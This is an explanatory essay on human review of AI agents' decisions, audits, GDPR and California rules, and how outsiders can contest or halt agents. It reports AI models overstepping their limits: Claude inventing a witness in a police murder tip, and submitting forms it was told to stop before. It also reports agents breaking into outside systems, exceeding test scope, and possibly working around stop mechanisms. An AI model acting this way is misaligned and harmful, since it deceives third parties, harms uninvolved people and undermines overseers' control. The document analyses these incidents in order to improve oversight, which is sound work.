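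Missed errors are a particular problem for random audits, whose main purpose is to measure the agent's error rate. If reviewers catch 16 of the 20 errors in the sample, the shop will estimate an error rate of 3.2% instead of 4%, or 320 wrong decisions in the month instead of 400.

One remedy is to plant known errors. Suppose the shop mixes 50 old decisions known to be wrong into the 500 randomly drawn ones, without telling reviewers which they are. Errors now make up about 13% of the cases, so reviewers should be a little more alert. If they catch 43 of the 50 planted errors, or 86%, and 17 real ones, the shop can divide 17 by 0.86 to estimate that the random sample contained about 20 errors. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the shop will overestimate the share of real errors its reviewers catch.

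Planting errors can also give reviewers practice. In the 2007 experiments, several attempts to make people more willing to report rare targets failed, but it helped to retrain them briefly with frequent targets and full feedback on their answers.

Reviewers who see many errors may instead find mistakes that aren't there. Of the shop's 136 challenges, 96 are unjustified. If reviewers wrongly grant one in ten of those, the shop pays out about $770 it doesn't owe. The shop could test for this by planting persuasive complaints about decisions it knows were right.

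### When a human reviewer makes a flawed system easier to defend

If reviewers miss most errors, a rule that requires human review may do too little good and also cause harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes this argument after examining 41 such policies. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), Green argued that the policies often rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The policies may also give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. An official can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person checks every decision, which may end debate about whether to use the algorithm at all.

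The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how effective that reply could be. Leaving the final decision to a human appealed to job seekers about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A company could therefore hope to gain as much acceptance by adding a reviewer who never changes anything as by eliminating two-thirds of its wrongful rejections. The job seekers presumably expected the human to be useful, which is the expectation Green worries about.

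SmarterArticles describes two related ideas from 2019. Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people rubber-stamp automated decisions, and warned that their involvement can exempt a decision from the rules for fully automated ones. Madeleine Clare Elish wrote about the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails. The shop's reviewer could end up in this position if they approved 500 refusals in an afternoon and then had to answer for the worst of them.

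Amazon's warehouses show why supervisors' power to override an automated system is, by itself, little evidence that they correct its errors. In a 2018 letter, a lawyer for the company told US labour officials that its productivity system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". After The Verge published the letter, Amazon denied that workers lost their jobs automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. Amazon had fired about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year at its Baltimore warehouse, which employed about 2,500 people. To judge the safeguard, an outsider would need to know how often supervisors had overridden the system and what happened to those who did.

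The most natural reply to Green is that reviewers perform badly under bad conditions, which organisations can change. Johann Laux's 2024 paper, which Crick also summarises, focuses on the institution rather than the individual reviewer, including its incentives and the competence and information it provides. The experience of the Board of Veterans' Appeals supports this view. Its elite attorneys approved many flawed decisions when recording an error made the Board look worse, and better training would have done little to solve that.

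Another reply is that people in automated systems have many roles besides correcting errors, as Rebecca Crootof and colleagues pointed out in 2023. They may explain a decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down, or give the public somebody to talk to. A reviewer who catches few mistakes can still do some of these things well. This applies to the kettle customer, who may value talking to a person. But it doesn't fully answer Green's objection, because a pleasant conversation with someone who can't fix anything is one way a bad system becomes more acceptable.

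Under the proposal in Green's 2022 paper, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then approve or reject the plan. Green doesn't propose removing people and leaving the algorithms running. A shop has no comparable democratic procedure, but a regulator could ask it how many planted errors its reviewers catch. Green's criticism is therefore much stronger against rules that only require a person to be present than against rules that require evidence of what the person achieves.

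### What the law counts as a real review

The largest penalty so far for leaving people out of decisions came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. If a driver's ratings stayed low, the suspension could become permanent. The authority found that this broke Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits fully automated decisions, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the process. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation.

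Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers suspended over suspected fraud, such as those flagged by software for needless detours.

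The decision gives little guidance on what a reviewer has to do. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that the deactivations counted as automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention". If Uber had employed someone to click "confirm" on each suspension, the Dutch authority would have had to decide whether that was enough human intervention.

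EU guidelines require human involvement that is "not a token review", as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*, so a rubber stamp doesn't exempt a company from Article 22. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance calls for reviewers who have genuine authority to overrule the system and who use it when they should, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). This directly addresses Wagner's warning. But it is hard to prove that a review was a token one, because a reviewer who approves 97% of an agent's decisions may be careless or may be reviewing a good agent.

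California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The act prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, which no other US state does, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a human corroborate the result, so employers are likely to argue that the system was only one factor among several.

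CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes how this will work from 1 July 2027. The human must corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, samples of work or witness interviews. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not rely on it. A worker who is disciplined or dismissed gets a notice stating that a system was the primary basis for the decision, with a human contact and instructions for requesting a description of the data used.

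The weak point is the word "or", because a reviewer who may use the same data as the system can repeat its mistake. In the kettle case, for example, the order history fully corroborates the refusal. An earlier version of the bill was stricter and required employers to have the reviewer "conduct an independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. "Corroborate" is also a poor instruction for someone prone to deference, because it directs them to look for reasons to agree. The duty to reject misleading output helps, but only if the reviewer notices that the output is misleading.

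The penalty is a modest $500 per violation, although the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement. A law professor quoted by SmarterArticles points out that workers can't sue under the act themselves. If a proper investigation takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour, skipping it saves $100, so the $500 penalty alone deters an employer only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%.

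Britain has only recommendations on this question so far. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" isn't enough for meaningful involvement. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, says the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. He adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act within the time available. The government let its deadline for responding pass without making any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

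Between them, these sources ask for four things, which the shop could provide as follows:

- Information. The reviewer sees the customer's evidence and can contact the customer or the parcel company, as well as reading the order history that misled the agent.
- Independence. The reviewer forms a view before seeing the agent's, and doesn't earn a bonus for upholding refusals. An outside reviewer, like the bodies that hear disputes about online platforms, would go further.
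- Time. The shop limits how many cases a reviewer handles in a day, and doesn't treat a fast approval as a sign of efficiency.
- Power. The reviewer can pay the refund and reopen the account without asking the team that runs the agent, and can report a bad rule to someone able to change it.

These conditions make each review take longer, so the shop can do fewer. Suppose reviewers take half an hour instead of fifteen minutes, and the system escalates 250 cases instead of 500. If 32% are still wrong, that leaves 80 errors to catch. Careful reviewers who miss errors only as often as people in the baggage experiment did will correct about 72 of them. Staff who clicked through all 500 cases and caught errors at the testers' average rate would correct 22.

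## People who never dealt with the agent, and actions that cannot be undone

Even a careful reviewer with half an hour per case can correct only decisions that come up for review and can still be reversed. Appeals procedures are designed for cases where the company knows whom it has decided about, that person has heard of the decision, and somebody can reverse it. The kettle customer's case meets these conditions because the shop has their name, the refusal arrived in the chat, and the $80 can still be paid. But the shop has never heard of the customer's father, nobody told him about the cancelled order, and if his present was the last one in stock, reopening the account won't bring it back.

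Agents can easily affect people like the father because they send messages, fill in forms and use other organisations' websites, including a police department's in the summer of 2026.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, at about 11:30 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street it had found on the page. The model had not seen anyone, and the page contained no description to match.

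Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in anywhere, open an account, buy things, enter personal details or send anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. That may well be right, but the police received a first-person witness statement with nothing to mark it as an example.

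Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. The police department's email system marked the notification as spam, and nobody there read it. Anthropic had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, but it started with cybersecurity tests and left the lower-risk ones for later, so it didn't find the tip until 28 September. It shut down the test that day and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. Anthropic says it told them as soon as it finished its technical review. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

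Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is true as far as anyone knows, but Anthropic's own controls had little to do with it. The police credited their human-review safeguards, but the spam filter had stopped the tip before any human saw it, which also kept the police from noticing that something odd had come in. If the tip had got through, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or for whoever happened to be on that street.

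According to press reports that Novaknown collected, Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications, all incomplete, to the State Department, which processed none of them.

### Which triggers would have caught the tip

Only a threshold could have stopped the tip before it went out. Requiring a person to approve every form sent to an outside website would have been enough. But the test consisted of doing things on web pages, so that rule might have sent a large share of the runs to a reviewer. A narrower rule for police and government sites would have sent far fewer, but someone has to think of such a rule beforehand, and whoever wrote Anthropic's list of forbidden actions evidently didn't.

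Requiring review when the model reports enough doubt looks less promising, because the model may have had no doubt to report if it treated its text as an example. Relying on the model to follow the rule is also unsafe. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted the form because it predicted another confirmation page. Software that intercepts the request doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

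Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic alarm of roughly this kind that the company has built. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the alarm blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The tip probably wouldn't have triggered it, because this test was meant to use live websites.

A random audit could have caught the tip only after the model had sent it, and an audit of 5% of the runs would have missed this one 19 times in 20. But a reviewer who did draw the run could easily have recognised the error without an expert's help, because the model had invented a witness.

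A random draw is more likely to catch such actions when they are common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A random draw of ten of those runs would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of the nine.

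The search in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is at the other extreme, covering about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four break-ins to outsiders' systems that the company already knew about, and nothing else as serious. If each break-in was in a single transcript, an even chance of finding at least one by random sampling would have required drawing about 77 million transcripts, or 16% of the total.

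A targeted search is clearly better for such rare events, but it can only find those in the transcripts it covers. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four break-ins. It missed the fourth because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

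Neither the police nor the victim's family could have challenged the tip before 7 October, because they didn't know it existed. Even a detective who had read it in July would have seen only a vague message from someone who left the name and contact fields blank, and would have had no reason to connect it to Anthropic. A challenge budget would have made no difference, because there were no challenges to limit.

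### Why outsiders are worse off than users

Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agents. Only 2 clearly described recovery, such as reversing or repairing what the agent did, and only 4 clearly described checks by something sufficiently independent of the agent. By comparison, 40 clearly described how the agent reaches its tools. The sample was not representative because Shi and DiFranzo favoured documents with a lot of technical detail, so an average document about an agent may well contain even less.

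These gaps matter to users too, but a user at least knows that an agent is involved. The kettle customer can scroll up, read the refusal and reply to it. People who didn't delegate the task often have no conversation to go back to and no account with the company. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a company can hold a complete technical record of an action while the person affected has no notice of it, no way to identify it and no way to get it corrected. They also cite Riedl and Desai, who argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to agents' relations with third parties.

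Even good proposals can leave outsiders without a clear way to contest an agent's actions. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. In their scheme, authority passes from the human to the deployer, then to the agent, and finally to a "tool endpoint", such as a website or database. The human who delegated the authority must be able to contest the result. The Philadelphia police appear only at the endpoint, as the owners of a website that the agent used.

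### What a stranger would need in order to object

A right to challenge an agent's decision is useful to outsiders only if they can learn that an agent acted, find out whose it was, and see a record of what it did, and if someone is obliged to answer them.

Outsiders are easiest to notify when the agent already sends them something. If the tip had begun with a line saying that an AI wrote it during a test, the police could have thrown it away at once. Victims of break-ins are harder to notify because they receive no message that could carry a label. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three companies Claude was first found to have hacked hadn't noticed. Only the company running the agent can tell such victims, and only if it checks its own records.

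An outsider can also know that something has happened without knowing who is responsible. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The usual proposal for tracing an agent's actions is to give each one an identifier. In Shi and DiFranzo's version, the identifier links the full technical record to simpler accounts for different readers. Someone outside the company may need only the part that involved them, the authority the agent claimed, the organisation responsible and a way to get a correction. Shi and DiFranzo also discuss work by South and colleagues on authenticated delegation, in which a user gives an agent authority that has a defined scope,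 is recorded and can be withdrawn.

If the police form had arrived with the company's name and an action number, one email would have settled the matter. The software that sends the request, not the model, should attach this information, since a model that invents a witness could also invent a number. But a malicious operator would leave it out, and the police can't refuse all tips without a name, because frightened witnesses may need to stay anonymous. Identifiers will therefore help mostly with agents whose deployers are willing to be found. Those probably include the agents behind the tip, the visa applications and the father's cancelled order.

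An identifier also doesn't show whether an agent was allowed to act. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is acting, from authorisation, which establishes whether they may. If somebody else's agent cancels a traveller's booking, the traveller needs both, so the record has to contain more than a name. Surapani and colleagues' scheme for describing an action suggests that the record should cover who delegated the task and through whom, what the agent did and to what, the limits of its authority, when it acted, and what material prompted it to act.

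Anthropic found the tip because it had a record of it. A deployer that deleted its transcripts after 60 days would have lost this transcript 12 days before the discovery. Showing full records to strangers also raises a privacy problem, because they may contain the user's messages. But Shi and DiFranzo note that a summary may leave out the evidence a challenge needs. An independent reviewer could read the full record and give the outsider the relevant part.

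It was easy to tell who had to answer complaints in Philadelphia, because Anthropic had made the model, chosen the task and run the agent. More often, a user gives the instruction, one company deploys the agent and another built the model, and each can refer a complaint to the others. The deployer is the most sensible first contact because it can read the record, stop the agent and recover its costs from the model's developer by contract, while a stranger can do none of these. Existing laws on automated decisions don't require deployers to answer complaints from outsiders, because those laws protect people subject to a decision.

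### Approval, delay or compensation

Some actions can no longer be undone by the time anyone objects. A deployer can have a person approve such actions beforehand, announce them and wait for objections before acting, or go ahead and compensate the people harmed.

Suppose the shop also prints photo books, and its agent deletes old accounts along with the pictures stored in them. Let *e* be the chance that a deletion is wrong, *H* the harm it does, *b* the share of wrong deletions that someone stops during a waiting period, and *D* the cost of the wait, including the review of any objections. The delay is worth it when

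*D* < *e* × *b* × *H*

If one deletion in 100 is wrong, each wrong one does $500 of harm, and someone objects in time to 40% of the wrong ones, the delay prevents an average of $2 of harm per deletion. Keeping the pictures for another month and handling a few objections might cost $1 per deletion. Having a person approve each deletion costs $7.50 and prevents at most $5 of harm, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

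The table shows each option's net gain per deletion, assuming that a reviewer catches half of the errors without an objection to guide them.

| Harm done by a wrong deletion | Approval of every deletion | Delay, with 40% of wrong deletions stopped | Delay, with 10% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$5.00 | +$1.00 | −$0.50 |
| $5,000 | +$17.50 | +$19.00 | +$4.00 |
| $10,000 | +$42.50 | +$39.00 | +$9.00 |

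When the harm exceeds about $6,500, approval is better than either delay, because the reviewer catches more errors and the extra cost no longer matters much. For less serious harm, a delay can be better if the right people hear about it. The last column could describe a shop that emails only the account holder, when the pictures in a shared album matter most to a sister who has never used the site. If nobody who cares gets the notice, *b* is zero and the delay does no good, however great the harm.

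Waiting is sometimes riskier than this. A week's notice before an account closure gives an honest customer time to object, but it also gives a thief time to spend stolen gift cards. The shop could freeze the gift cards during the week and delay only the steps it can't reverse, such as cancelling orders and deleting data. It should also tell the order's recipient. The shop may not know that the recipient is the customer's father, but it has his address.

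Messages don't fit this scheme well. The police couldn't have objected to a tip before seeing it, and a notice that an AI agent planned to send one would already have given them all the information they needed. For a message to a stranger, the realistic safeguards are a label on the message and, for sensitive recipients, approval before it is sent.

The shop pays no compensation for the 99 deletions in 100 that are right. Compensation works well when money can replace what someone lost, as with a nonrefundable ticket, but badly for family photographs, and it is hard to say what sum would suit a murder victim's relatives if detectives had spent weeks on an invented lead. It also goes only to people who claim it. If 40% of the people who lose pictures do, the shop would have to pay $1,250 per claim to bear the full cost of $500 losses, just as a rare audit needs a large penalty. Strangers who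 can't tell which company's agent harmed them won't claim at all, and a shop that expects this has little reason to be careful with their property.

### Who may halt an agent

On 28 September, Anthropic stopped the test that had produced the tip, and the police still knew nothing about it. Stopping the test protected the next website but left the false statement in the police's tip records. A review could have identified the tip as false and led to a correction, without preventing another false tip an hour later.

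Perez, a law professor, argues that lawmakers treat halting AI too much as an engineering question. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez thinks the law must also settle who may use it, what evidence they need, and whose knowledge counts.

An escalator is the simplest case, because anyone can see the danger and anyone may press the stop button. Yet when a man fell and was caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. A needless stop can also injure people by throwing them off balance.

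Perez's next examples are harder to stop. Operators have to shut down chemical and similar plants in the right order, and on a railway, stopping one train affects others. With AI agents, control may be split among the developer, the deployer and the owners of the systems the agents use. Stopping the agents in one place can leave them running in another, and a capable agent might try to get around the stop. Hugging Face, for instance, could remove OpenAI's intruding agents from its own systems, but it had no power to switch them off.

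Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents to find out how often anyone halts a harmful system. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept. The true share is probably lower, because a system that somebody stops in time may never cause a reportable incident. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to act. For physical harms and agents, it was mostly the technical means. This difference suggests that giving regulators the power to halt agents would often achieve little by itself.

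Binding requirements for stopping AI systems are currently rare. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found such requirements in seven. Governments have had to improvise. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

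Perez would require companies to maintain the means to stop an agent at every point where somebody could halt it. Public authorities would get emergency power to order a stop at the level of the infrastructure that agents run on, and regulators and independent evaluators would get enforceable access to the evidence. Since some stops will fail, Perez also wants fallbacks that don't rely on AI.

Fewer people should be able to halt an agent than to request a review. A mistaken request costs the shop $7.50, while a mistaken halt delays about 330 decisions a day, and a competitor or fraudster might want to cause one. But a halt needn't cover everything the agent does. The police could reasonably have the power to shut an agent out of their own website on suspicion alone, because the agent's other work would continue. Similarly, the shop's refunds staff could suspend account closures and leave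 refunds running. Only the shop's management, or a regulator with stronger evidence, would then be able to halt the whole agent.

Someone can usually halt an agent on less proof than a reviewer needs to reverse a decision, because they can restart it if the suspicion proves wrong. Perez complains that the rules seldom address halts. None of the 40 instruments fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. If the father's complaint led the shop to suspend account closures, the shop would first need to keep the records of those already made. Before letting the agent resume, it should correct the rule on missing parcels and find any other people's orders that the agent cancelled under that rule.
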